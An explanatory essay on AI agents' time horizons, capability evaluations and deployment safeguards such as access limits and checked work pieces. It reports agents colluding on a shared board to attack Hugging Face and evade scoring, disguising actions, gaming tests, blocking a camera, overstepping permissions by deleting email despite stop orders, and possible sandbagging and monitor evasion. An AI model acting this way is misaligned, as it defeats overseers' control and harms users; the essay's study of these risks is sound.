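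The better explanation for the incidents is therefore that the models discounted evidence about where they were or what they had permission to do, rather than that the tasks were too long for them. The long runs gave them more time to act on those mistakes. None of these experiments compared short and long versions of the same exercise, so how much length contributed is uncertain.

### Which harms would shorter tasks have prevented?

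Ending the runs earlier would have prevented some of the damage. A limit of less than 24 hours would probably have stopped the internal research model before its target shut down, and a limit of 1,800 actions would have stopped Opus 4.7 before it found the real company. Mythos 5 didn't publish its package until around action 1,400, so a limit of 1,000 would have prevented that too. But a limit wouldn't have changed the plan, and a model that found a quicker way to carry it out would have finished before the limit.

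Shorter assignments would have helped most with errors that grew over time. A reviewer who checked the persona agent's work after five hours could have seen that it was dropping its best ideas on weak evidence, with most of the six days still left. The reviewer would also have had far less to read. Repeating the page limit and the exploration rules with each new assignment might have kept the agents from ignoring them.

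False reports and shortcuts can also occur in short tasks. During a short assignment, an agent can repeat an experiment, keep the better score and leave the repeat out of its report. Deleting an account takes one action, so a five-minute task carries some of the same risk as a long one if the agent has the same access. A short task can also be impossible, and an agent with no way to quit may then look for a solution somewhere it shouldn't.

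Dividing up the work wouldn't have supplied the missing research judgement either. Somebody would still have had to decide which hypotheses deserved a better test and when to start again, and the agents made those decisions badly.

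## What goes wrong when a model's horizon is underestimated?

Companies decide how closely to watch a model, and which safeguards it needs, partly from tests of what it can do. If the tests miss some of its ability, the company prepares for a weaker model than the one it is running. The tests may be too easy, the scaffold or token budget may limit the agent, or the model may do badly on purpose. Testing agents one at a time may also miss what they can do if they later find a way to work together.

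### Tests that are too easy

METR's original suite had too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models of 2026 precisely. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The length of task that the model completes half the time could therefore be anywhere from about one eight-hour working day to about seven.

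Claude Mythos 5, released in June, solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. These weaknesses support that conclusion, but METR didn't have enough hard tasks to find the length at which the model fails.

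For later models, METR relied more on information from Anthropic. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) drew mainly on the company's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied. METR added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.

In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, METR (2026) judged the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and a strong result on one test, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. If a developer underestimates its own model, an evaluator that depends on the developer's information may well repeat the mistake.

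More hard tasks would help measure a model's horizon, but an exact figure may not be the most important information for safety decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* thought METR might be able to tell whether next year's models speed up work tenfold, but not whether their horizon exceeds 200 hours.

### Weak scaffolds and small budgets

A published horizon describes a model in a particular scaffold with a particular budget. The *StateM* scaffold raised GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench from 83% to 92%, which multiplies its odds of success by about 2.4. If METR's curve applied to these tasks with a slope of 0.8, the horizon would be almost three times as long for the same model. So a horizon that was accurate at release can become an underestimate when someone writes better software around the model.

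*You're gonna need a bigger boat* argued that scaffolds produced much of the progress of 2025, and that METR was missing it by not testing the companies' own coding tools. Commenters pointed out that METR had tested Claude Code and Codex, the most obvious of these tools, and the author accepted the correction. The general argument about scaffolds still holds.

A tight limit on tokens can also make an agent's horizon look shorter than it is. *How good is Mythos?* reviews results from the UK government's AI Security Institute on a simulated cyberattack of 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 steps in the best of ten attempts. Performance varied considerably with the token limit, so the institute plots progress against tokens used instead of reporting a single score. METR's reviewers check whether agents had enough tokens to finish, which should catch the worst cases. A company that limits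 tokens in its tests to save money, then lifts the limit for real work, would lack that check.

### Does a model ever do badly on purpose?

A model that recognises a test could hide some of its ability, for example to avoid further restrictions. There is good evidence that models recognise tests, but much less that they then score lower on purpose.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audits of how its models behave. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the audit transcripts met that standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in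 either direction or size. The audits also examine conduct rather than ability, so the 43% can't be read as a rate of deliberate failure.

Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model more careful. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions after reasoning that its environment was contrived. It tended to treat the environment as a puzzle with an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences. A model that thinks this way may try harder on a capability test.

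Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This matters because evaluators may take a low score as evidence that a model can't help someone build a weapon. A model can fake a low score more easily than a high one, so deliberate failure would make it look safer than it is.

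This has the weakest evidence of the possible causes of an underestimated horizon. In the best-documented incident of 2026, agents made extraordinary efforts to score higher.

### What 1,200 agents did together

On July 8, OpenAI began evaluating how well agents can exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat. These agents noticed traces of others in a service they all used, and one of them set up a shared message board.

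METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined the board within hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

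The group reached milestones that METR judged no agent could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. In a time-horizon test, an agent that does this fails, and the evaluator rates the model as weaker.

The agents also organised themselves. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

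A small calculation shows why results for single runs can mislead. Suppose an attack needs five discoveries in a row, and each agent has a 2% chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone completes all five about three times in a billion. Now give 140 agents to each discovery and let them share whatever they find. The chance that at least one of the 140 succeeds is

1 − 0.98^140 ≈ 94%

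and the chance that the group of 700 completes all five is 0.94^5, or about 74%.

This exaggerates what a real group can do, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same things. The group also has to recognise a discovery, which is easier in hacking, where an attempt visibly works or doesn't, than in research, where a wrong idea could spread as quickly as a right one. METR's investigation gives no time horizon for the group, so nobody knows how many hours of human work the cooperation was worth.

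The agents also misjudged their own situation. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and spent days trying to get around a check that METR understands OpenAI had never put in place. This belief made the incident much larger, because they could have cheated successfully with something they had found in the first hours.

The incident was also hard to understand afterwards. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it did, though only on a small scale. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can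 no longer guarantee that agents won't band together and escape their test environments.

Tests of single agents can't support such a guarantee. An evaluator would have to test groups of agents, giving them as much access to each other as they might realistically get, and the cost of testing grows with the number of agents.

### Thresholds for automated research

AI companies' safety policies call for a closer look or stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain abilities. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine-learning research among the areas where future models may pose severe risks. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research, and the argument over whether its models have reached it is about how much AI speeds up the company's work.

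METR has used time horizons to help judge a model's risk. It estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and called the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. METR had already found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated research. An underestimate could do more damage in this kind of argument than in a single assessment, because the conclusion about each model relies on the conclusion about the one before it.

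Anthropic's threshold shows how hard it can be to notice a crossing. The public version of the company's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

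METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a factor of about 1.7, but the range is wide enough that the true factor could be above or below two.

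Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate and thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed the threshold. The estimate makes Anthropic's decision not to do so hard to defend as a firm finding, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had rated that model well below the company's human researchers and described its effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. However, a model that is well below a human researcher can still speed up the work of a company with many researchers.

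METR (2026) had already written in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions and did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR's pre-release evaluations don't provide the missing evidence. The one for Claude Opus 5.5 gathered evidence about research ability, but METR did not intend it to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

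If a model crosses a threshold unnoticed, the company keeps the precautions it chose for a weaker one, while the model does a growing share of the work on its successors. A summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 2*, describes how this could happen under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, which relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. When a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic has to discuss how it changes the previous risk report. If tests can no longer measure the difference between two models, a large improvement may look like a small one and never prompt that discussion. Because METR judged the risk from the July models to be low, the harm so far is probably lost warning time.

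### Are long plans dangerous in themselves?

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that a sufficiently capable long-term planner would be dangerous even if its developers knew exactly what they had built and how capable it was.

The argument concerns an agent trained to collect as much reward as possible over a long period. People can switch such an agent off or change its reward, so a good plan may include preventing them. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose an agent loses 10 points by disabling a safeguard and then earns an extra point every day. Over a week it would lose 3 points overall, so an agent that looks only that far ahead has no reason to do it, but over a year it would gain 355.

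Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests could show a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent to be safe. The agent might behave well as long as people could stop it, and a test that gave it a real chance to escape control would be dangerous. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building such agents and control the resources needed to build them.

The horizon in this argument is how far ahead an agent values results, which differs from METR's measure of how long a task an agent can finish. An agent could complete a 12-hour job without valuing any results that come after the job ends. In practice the two may increase together, because companies that want agents to complete longer tasks have reason to reward them for later results.

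The obvious objection is that a ban broad enough to rule out dangerous planners could also rule out the agents that companies most want, because useful work requires long plans. An agent that repairs a large program over several days, for example, has to do things on Monday that become useful only on Thursday.

Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to keep some of the benefit in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for rewards that come later:

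credit for step t = r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

In MONA, a step earns only its own reward, plus the approval of an overseer who judges whether it looks like a good step towards the long-term goal:

credit for step t = r(t) + a(t)

The agent can still take a step now for a later benefit, as long as the overseer understands why the step is worth taking. If a step only sets up a later trick, the agent receives no extra reward for it when the trick works.

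In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded when the program passed. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, but with MONA it did not. In a simple grid world, an agent had to push a box into a hole in view of a camera. It learned to block the camera and go on collecting reward under ordinary training, and to do the job as intended under MONA.

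MONA doesn't prevent cheating that fits within a single step. The overseer also has to judge each step by what it seems likely to achieve, because approval based on actual results would again reward the agent for what happens later. And the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise, which could be a serious loss in research, where the best next step is often unclear even to experts. The experiments were tiny compared with agent runs that last for days, so they show that the method can work but don't show how much ability a company would give up by using it.

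### How much can a model work out without writing it down?

Many safeguards depend on a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. These safeguards work best if the model can't plan anything complicated without writing it down, so the model's time horizon without visible reasoning also matters for safety.

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in the OpenAI investigation, estimated models' time horizon on maths problems without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For his LessWrong post at the end of 2025, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, he gave models easy problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes, and the horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. At that pace, the best models would reach about nine minutes by December 2026.

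METR's horizon for Opus 4.5 on software tasks, with reasoning and tools, was 5 hours 20 minutes, about 90 times Greenblatt's figure for maths without written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long people would need. Still, a gap this large suggests that these models have to write down much of their thinking in any long piece of work, where a monitor can read it.

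The figure of three and a half minutes applies to a single answer, though. An agent that takes hundreds of steps can do a little hidden thinking at each one and leave itself harmless-looking notes in between, so its hidden thinking over a whole run could add up to much more. If developers underestimate this ability, they will trust their monitors too much. METR has built a prototype test that measures the risk more directly, by checking whether monitors catch agents doing side tasks and whether the agents can evade the monitors.

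In the OpenAI incident, the main difficulty was the amount of text, which was far more than people could read, and not hidden reasoning. Agents wrote plainly that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then joined in anyway.

### The ordinary cost of assigning too little

A company that underestimates an agent can lose much of the time the agent would have saved. Suppose that writing instructions for a task and reviewing the result takes 20 minutes, whatever the task's length. If an agent can do a job that would take a person four hours, the company saves 3 hours 40 minutes. If the company allows only one-hour tasks, somebody has to split the job into four parts and write instructions and review the result for each, so the saving falls to 2 hours 40 minutes. If the job can't be split, a person does all of it and the company saves nothing.

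A company that doubts its agent may also require approval for each action. In the invented bug fix from the beginning, the agent ran 60 commands in 20 minutes. If it had to ask before each one, the user would get a request every 20 seconds, or 1,440 over eight hours of such jobs. If one command in a thousand is harmful, about 1,439 of those requests should be approved, and the user soon learns to approve them all without reading. The company still has an approval step, and may have given the agent wider access because of it, but the user is no longer checking the commands.

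Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that people stop approving every action, but fatigue may not be the only reason. New users let the agent act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

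## Should deployments be limited to the demonstrated horizon?

A horizon limit bars deployers from giving an agent any task longer than its demonstrated horizon. This is sensible for work that is hard to check, but it is a poor general rule because it would forbid some harmless long tasks and allow some short ones that could do harm. It works better as a limit on how much work an agent does between checks, combined with strict limits on what the agent can do without asking.

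### The case for a limit

A company can measure a demonstrated horizon on its own past tasks, and two managers with the same results should arrive at the same limit. Other ways of controlling agents often depend on someone's judgement of a job's risk. Staff can apply the limit without knowing much about AI, since they only have to ask whether a job would take one of them more than, say, an hour.

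If someone checks every task, the limit also restricts how much work an unnoticed error can spoil and gives the reviewer a manageable amount to read.

An agent's success rate can fall without warning on tasks longer than those a company has tested. A team that tested Qwen2.5-72B only on the short chains of links in Mittal's experiments would have seen a perfect record and missed its collapse on longer chains. Mittal advises companies to measure reliability per step on their own tasks and to stay below the horizon this implies. This advice is sound even though the paper's forecasts for long tasks are unsound.

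Finally, a company can raise the limit as evidence grows, much as it gives a new employee larger jobs over time. But success on one-hour tasks is weak evidence that an agent can complete four-hour ones, and the limit rules out the deployments that would provide better evidence. The company can instead test the agent on copies of four-hour jobs that are already finished, since nobody will use the results.

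A limit on task length gives weaker protection when a model is more capable than its overseers believe. An agent that starts afresh every hour still has less opportunity to carry out a plan that takes days. But the 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board had started as separate runs, and limiting the length of each agent's task would not have stopped them from leaving work for each other.

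### The case against a limit

A task's length is a weak proxy for its danger. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Instead, it began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

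No reasonable horizon limit would have prevented this. A person takes seconds to decide what to do with one email, and by METR's way of counting, thousands of such decisions are a short task done many times. The agent had also shown it could do the job, since the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and Yue's instruction appears to have dropped out when the software compressed the mail to fit the model's context. The failure depended on the amount of text, which human completion time doesn't measure.

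Length doesn't predict success very well either, since OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for serving its models. A single limit in hours would be too strict for the first kind of work or too loose for the second. A company can set a separate limit for each kind, but then it needs separate test tasks for each.

Those tests soon go out of date. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days and a company always uses the latest model but tests only every six months, the horizon will be about 2.6 times the last measurement by the time of the next test. Keeping the old limit may still be unsafe, because a new model can be better on average but worse at the company's own tasks.

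The limit can also be much shorter than the agent's real ability. In the worked example with invented data, the company could demonstrate a horizon of only 15 minutes, although its agent's 90% horizon was estimated at 48 minutes from the fitted curve. A small company may never collect enough tasks to demonstrate a longer one.

Managers can also get around the limit. Somebody has to estimate how long each job would take a person, and a manager who wants to hand over a three-hour job has a reason to estimate it at one hour. The manager could also split it into three jobs and approve the results of the first two without reading them.

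Software can't enforce the limit directly, because it can measure how long the agent runs but not how long a person would need for the task. A deployer can cap the run with an outside timer as a backstop, but shouldn't rely on the agent to keep track of time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Fable 5.1 to work for the shortest of three periods, it exceeded that period in 79% of runs, and its median run was 1.8 times as long as requested. They asked agents to fill the period rather than stay within it, so agents might comply better with a stated maximum.

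### Can checked pieces replace a limit?

A deployer can divide a long project into short pieces and check each one before the agent continues, instead of refusing the project. More frequent checks catch errors sooner but take more time, so the best length for a piece balances the two.

Assume that the agent has a half-life of h hours. It completes a piece of length L with probability 2^(−L/h), so it needs 2^(L/h) attempts on average. Each attempt costs L for the work and c for the check. Dividing the total by L gives the expected cost per hour of finished work:

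(1 + c/L) × 2^(L/h)

As pieces get longer, the first factor falls because there are fewer checks, and the second rises because each failure wastes more work. The figures below are for an agent with a half-life of 10 hours and checks that take 15 minutes.

| Length of each piece | Success rate per attempt | Cost per hour of finished work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 98% | 2.03 h |
| 1 hour | 93% | 1.34 h |
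| 1.8 hours | 88% | 1.29 h |
| 4 hours | 76% | 1.40 h |
| 10 hours | 50% | 2.05 h |
| 20 hours | 25% | 4.05 h |

Pieces about 1.8 hours long cost the least, and any length from one to three hours costs at most 4% more. The hypothetical company's limit would require fifteen-minute pieces, which need so many checks that they cost almost as much as doing all ten hours in one go.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best length:

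L × (L + c) = c × h / ln 2

When checks are short compared with the pieces, the best length is therefore roughly 1.2 × √(c × h). If the half-life rises fourfold to 40 hours, the best length only about doubles, to 3.7 hours. So deployers should lengthen the pieces as models improve, but more slowly than the horizon grows.

The same formula gives the time required for a stricter success rate. If the company wants the agent to succeed on 95% of attempts, the pieces can be 44 minutes long, and the time required is 1.41 hours, about 9% above the minimum. At 99%, the pieces shrink to 9 minutes and the time rises to 2.75 hours, more than twice the minimum.

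All this depends on four assumptions.

- **Perfect checks.** Every check catches every failure and rejects no good work.
- **Independent retries.** A second attempt has the same chance as the first, whatever went wrong.
- **Separable pieces.** Somebody can divide the project in advance, judge each piece by itself, and pass on everything the next piece needs.
- **A common unit of cost.** An hour's worth of agent work costs the same as an hour of checking.

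The last assumption is usually wrong but easy to correct. If agent work costs a tenth as much as a reviewer's time, wasted attempts matter less and the best length for a piece rises to 4.9 hours. But agent work isn't always cheap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

How well a task splits into pieces is harder to reduce to a number. A reviewer can approve a database design in the first piece and learn only in the fifth that it can't hold the data. The agent also starts each new piece without anything it knew earlier and didn't write down.

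### Checks that miss errors

Suppose the agent does a ten-hour project in five two-hour pieces, and the checks miss 20% of failures. On each attempt, the agent succeeds 87.1% of the time, and it fails without the reviewer noticing 2.6% of the time. Of the pieces that the reviewer accepts, 2.6 / (87.1 + 2.6), or 2.9%, are therefore faulty. The chance that at least one of five accepted pieces is faulty is

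1 − 0.971^5 ≈ 14%

The next table compares this with a single check after ten hours.

| Failures the checks miss | Finished projects with an error, five pieces | Finished projects with an error, one piece |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 20% | 14% | 17% |
| 50% | 30% | 33% |

Splitting the project saves a lot of wasted work but hardly reduces the errors that get through, as long as the reviewer's miss rate stays the same. If the reviewer misses 20% of the errors in every piece, about 13% of finished projects would contain an error, however finely the deployer divided them.

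The improvement from splitting a project has to come from better checking. Short pieces may be checked better because a reviewer can read two hours' work more carefully than ten hours' work. If reviewers miss 20% of failures in short pieces and 50% in long ones, splitting cuts the share of faulty projects from 33% to 14%. A company can measure its own miss rates by planting known errors in pieces of different lengths and counting how many its reviewers find.

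Even the 14% figure holds only if an undetected error stays in its own piece. If the second piece builds on a mistake in the first, the agent's work on the second may be correct apart from that mistake, and a reviewer who checks only the second piece will see nothing wrong.

### Why retries don't help on some tasks

The cost formula assumes that every failure is random, but GPT-5 never solved about a third of the METR tasks near its horizon. Retrying a piece like that doesn't help, because a new copy of the model has the same gaps in its knowledge and tends to make the same mistake.

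When checks are imperfect, retrying a piece the agent always gets wrong can be worse than wasteful, because every attempt gives the reviewer another chance to miss the error. If each check misses 20% of failures, the reviewer has a 49% chance of accepting a wrong answer within three attempts. If the agent keeps trying until an answer passes, that answer is certain to be wrong.

A deployer can instead treat repeated failure as a sign that the agent can't do the piece. An agent that normally succeeds on 87% of two-hour pieces will fail the same piece three times in a row by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If 5% of pieces are beyond its ability, there is about a 96% chance that a piece it has failed three times is one of them. A person should then take over. Splitting the project still helps, because the person has to do only that piece.

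### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for splitting work. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with twenty disks requires 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Language models working alone go wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

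Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason in text before answering. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each question until one answer led every other by three votes.

If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

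1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At 99.9% accuracy, and with an answer needing a lead of three to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes. The system should then complete the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time, compared with almost never without voting.

The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate was about 0.1% for most answers but about 10% for those above roughly 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused. Discarding these answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, and such shared errors are the main threat to voting.

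The system solved the puzzle without error. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and the researchers found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder than the rest.

Here the smallest possible pieces were the cheapest. Voting has no fixed overhead like the 15-minute check, and two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, which becomes unlikely when each contains many moves. At 99% accuracy per move, the paper's formula implies that giving each call 100 moves would about double the cost, and giving it 1,000 would multiply it by roughly 17,000.

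Very little real work is as easy to split and check as this disk puzzle. The prompt contained the winning strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each call needed only the position of the disks and the last move, whereas the files in a software project don't record why somebody chose one design over another. Answers were short and exact, so a program could count matching votes, which is harder with bug fixes because two good ones can look completely different. The researchers also knew the correct move at every step in advance, so they could measure the model's accuracy cheaply before paying for the full run. A wrong vote wasted only a few tokens because nothing outside the system changed.

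Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They tested how well models carry out a plan, not how well models make one, and they note that a short program can solve the puzzle. In preliminary experiments, agents divided up large multiplications themselves, with promising results. They think the central open question is whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly divide this way.

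*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports such a difficulty in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that is only slightly less regular. Two blocks of pieces swap places on a single row by sliding and jumping. The researchers again supplied the strategy, used a separate model call for each move and held votes. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 12 pieces on each side, the success rate with voting was only 16%, although the puzzle takes just 168 moves.

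A few hard moves caused the failures. The model was almost always right on most moves, but on some it was wrong more than half the time and consistently made the same mistake. Taking more votes on those moves makes the correct answer less likely to win. If the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, the correct answer wins the vote 23% of the time with a required lead of three, and under 2% of the time with a required lead of ten.

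Pushkin and Abbé did better by making the subtasks larger. When the votes disagreed, they had the model work out eight moves instead of one, so that it could detect a wrong move that led to a contradiction. With this method, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle 76% of the time. Different moves were also hard for different models, so a second model may be more useful than a second attempt by the same one.

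Deployers need to know more than an agent's average accuracy to decide how finely to split a project. One piece that the agent consistently gets wrong can stop the whole project, and a piece can be so small that the agent lacks the context to see its mistake.

### Google's overnight run

In October, Google engineers asked an agent to speed up the company's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework for building agents, and let it work unsupervised for 11 hours (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026, *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*). The kit has nearly 800 source files and 17,000 automated tests.

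The first attempt used a one-paragraph prompt and lasted about two hours. The agent spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before it changed any of the kit's code, and it found real causes of delay. But it subtly changed a public data format and ran only 216 of the tests. For the second attempt, the engineers added the team's coding guidelines to the project and used a setting that preserves the goal when the software compresses the agent's history.

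This time the agent read 12 guideline files, measured the kit's speed on four kinds of work, and proposed six improvements across 32 files. Three minutes before the end, it found a bug in its own changes and ran all 16,892 tests again. Reviewers accepted two of the six proposals and rejected four. With the accepted changes, the kit loads 21% faster and takes about 40% less time to prepare long sessions.

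Here too, passing the tests was not enough to satisfy the code's maintainers. The rejection rate is weak evidence about overnight runs in general, because it comes from one run on one project, and Google published it to promote a new model.

The run was long but not dangerous. The engineers told the agent to submit its changes without merging them, so nothing reached users before a person had reviewed it. Reviewers could also accept two of the proposals without the rest. The failures wasted some computing and the time spent reviewing four rejected changes.

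The extra hours may not have been wasted. Parts of the two-hour attempt ended up in the final code, but during the longer run the agent followed the team's conventions and tested its changes properly. The new guidelines may explain as much of that improvement as the extra time does.

### Limits on access instead of length

Wang and colleagues specify a task by its goal, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and its budget. A horizon limit mostly concerns the budget. Yue's agent and the one that renamed itself Alex Turner both took actions they were not allowed to take.

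The main alternative to a horizon limit is to give agents only the access they need and enforce this in software. Yue wanted suggestions, so her agent needed to read her email but not to delete it. Without permission to delete, it could have forgotten her instruction without doing any harm. A written instruction is a much weaker safeguard. SmarterArticles cites an October experiment by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of runs.

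When a task requires risky actions, a deployer can let the agent act freely as long as somebody can undo the result, and require approval for the rest. The number of approvals could be small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through software, and classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would cut the 1,440 daily requests in the invented bug-fixing example to about 12. Claude did the classifying, and the share will be higher for an agent that answers customers than for one that edits code.

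Deployers can also make more actions reversible. An email program can hold outgoing messages for an hour, a file system can keep deleted files for a month, and a code repository can require review before a merge. This doesn't work for everything, since nobody can undo the disclosure of private data.

How easily someone can check the result matters as much as the demonstrated horizon. Google (2026) reported in August that teams of agents working for hours or days had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. One proof was more than 40 pages long, and the agents verified it in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The length of the agents' work hardly matters here, because a mistake anywhere in the proof would make the check fail, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one.

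Limits on access have weaknesses too. They can't prevent an agent from reaching a false conclusion. The agents that wrote the two rejected research papers abandoned their best ideas on thin evidence, which required no dangerous permissions. A report can also lead a company into a bad investment even if every change to the file can be undone. Access limits can also fail through human error, as when Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises turned out to be connected to the internet.

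A rule that combines the two kinds of limit could look like this:

1. Give the agent only the access the task needs, and enforce it outside the model.
2. Require approval for every irreversible action, however short the task.
3. If a check would catch nearly every failure, let the agent work as long as its budget allows.
4. Otherwise, let it go no further between checks than its demonstrated horizon for that kind of work.
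5. After two or three failures on the same piece, give the piece to a person.

The fourth point limits only how long the agent works unchecked, so the agent can spend weeks on a project if somebody can divide it and judge the parts. If nobody can, the limit applies to the entire task, and a person may have to do it.

The two kinds of limit would have had different effects in the cases above.

| Case | Effect of a horizon limit alone | Effect of limits on access and irreversible actions |
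| --- | --- | --- |
| Yue's inbox | None, because each decision takes seconds | Would have prevented the deletions |
| The two rejected research papers | Would have put a reviewer at the early decisions | None |
| Google's overnight run | Might have ruled it out | None, because nothing could merge without review |
| Proofs checked in Lean | Would probably have ruled them out | None |

Somebody has to decide what counts as irreversible and which checks catch nearly every failure, so the rule loses some of the simplicity that makes a horizon limit attractive. A company that can't make those judgements is better off simply limiting task length and giving agents very little access.

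### What deployers do now

Most people already let agents work for only short stretches. In Anthropic's study, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed stable over several months. Only the longest turns grew, and by mid-February they had shortened somewhat, possibly because the number of users had doubled.

Anthropic believes models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Some evidence comes from its own staff. As they gave Claude Code more freedom from August to December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

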